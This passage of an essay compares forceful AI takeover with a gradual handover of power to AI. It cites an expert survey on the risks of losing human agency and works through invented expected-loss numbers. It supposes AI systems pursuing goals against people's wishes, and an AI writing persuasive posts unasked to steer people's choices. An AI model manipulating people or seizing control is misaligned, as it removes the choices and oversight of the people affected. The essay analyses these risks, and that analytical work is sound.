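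The essay is still useful for testing intuitions. Hardly anyone in the story suffers, so a reader who finds its ending as bad as extinction by force must care a great deal about humanity continuing. Readers who find the ending acceptable probably think extinction is bad mainly because it harms the people who die.

It also shows how fragile consent can be. The essayist jokes that people could ask their AI for convincing blog posts on why it isn't so bad if robots take over. If the AI instead wrote them without being asked, because childless people took fewer resources to look after, everybody would be just as happy and make the same choices, but many readers would no longer consider those choices free.

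### How experts rank the loss of human agency

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over the following five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

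One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Experts didn't rate it among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power. It also wasn't among their five most common top concerns.

The experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10%, and loss of agency wasn't one of them, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%. AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes, which is closer to a forceful takeover, got 9%, and centralisation of power got 11%.

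So these experts saw a much smaller gap than Davidson, who guesses that everyone losing power to obedient AIs is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. But they were answering a different question, because the survey counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, and none of these has to be permanent. Experts could also interpret loss of agency in quite different ways. One was thinking of suicides among people who use AI as a therapist, while another mentioned gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values.

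The survey probably understates the risk of a slow handover relative to sudden disasters. Five years is a short time for people to gradually lose control of civilisation, and Saeri and colleagues say that experts may have found it easier to picture catastrophic harm from security threats than from gradual social change. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because people might neglect it for five years, when those years could be the only real chance to prevent the worst cases.

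The percentages may be too high, because the participants were specialists in AI risk, who often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. This matters less for the ranking if the specialists overestimated all the risks about equally.

### How the ranking flips

An expected-loss calculation shows why people who agree about many of the facts can still rank the two outcomes differently. All the numbers here are invented. Harm runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is as bad as extinction:

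expected loss = probability × (early harm + chance that it is never reversed × lasting harm)

Suppose a forceful takeover has a 5% chance of happening. It would do 30 points of early harm, plus 70 points of lasting harm in the 90% of cases where people never reverse it. If it happens, the expected harm is 30 + 0.9 × 70 = 93 points. Multiplying by 5% gives an expected loss of 4.65 points.

A quiet handover has a probability of 40%. It does 2 points of early harm, plus 20 points of lasting harm in the 30% of cases where people never reverse it. If it happens, the expected harm is 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 points, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. The takeover is more than eleven times as bad if it happens, but its expected loss is only about 1.5 times as large because the handover is eight times as likely.

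Fairly modest changes reverse the order:

| Change to the invented numbers | Handover | Takeover | Greater expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4.7 | Takeover |
| The handover has a probability of 70% | 5.6 | 4.7 | Handover |
| The handover has a probability of 70% and the takeover 15% | 5.6 | 14.0 | Takeover |
| People never reverse the handover in 70% of cases | 6.4 | 4.7 | Handover |
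| The handover's lasting harm is 60 points | 8.0 | 4.7 | Handover |
| The handover does 20 points of lasting good instead of harm | −1.6 | 4.7 | Takeover |

With the other starting numbers unchanged, the handover becomes the greater danger once the chance that people never reverse it passes about 48%. Kulveit and colleagues would probably set both that chance and the lasting harm high. Davidson would set the chance lower because he expects people to respond to problems as they appear. Bentham's Bulldog would defend something like the last row if the AIs met his conditions. In that row, reversing the handover is a loss because people would give up a better government.

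The calculation also treats the two outcomes as separate, although a handover could lead to a takeover. Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely lead to a faster seizure of power. If one handover in ten ended in a forceful takeover, the expected harm of a handover would be 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 93 = 16.5. Its expected loss would rise from 3.2 to 6.6, which is more than the 4.65 for takeovers without a prior handover.

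A handover could also make a takeover less likely, for instance if trustworthy AIs were better than people at stopping dangerous ones. If it cut the probability of a takeover from 5% to 1%, it would prevent 0.04 × 93, or about 3.7 points, of expected harm. That is nearly half of the 8 points expected from the handover itself.
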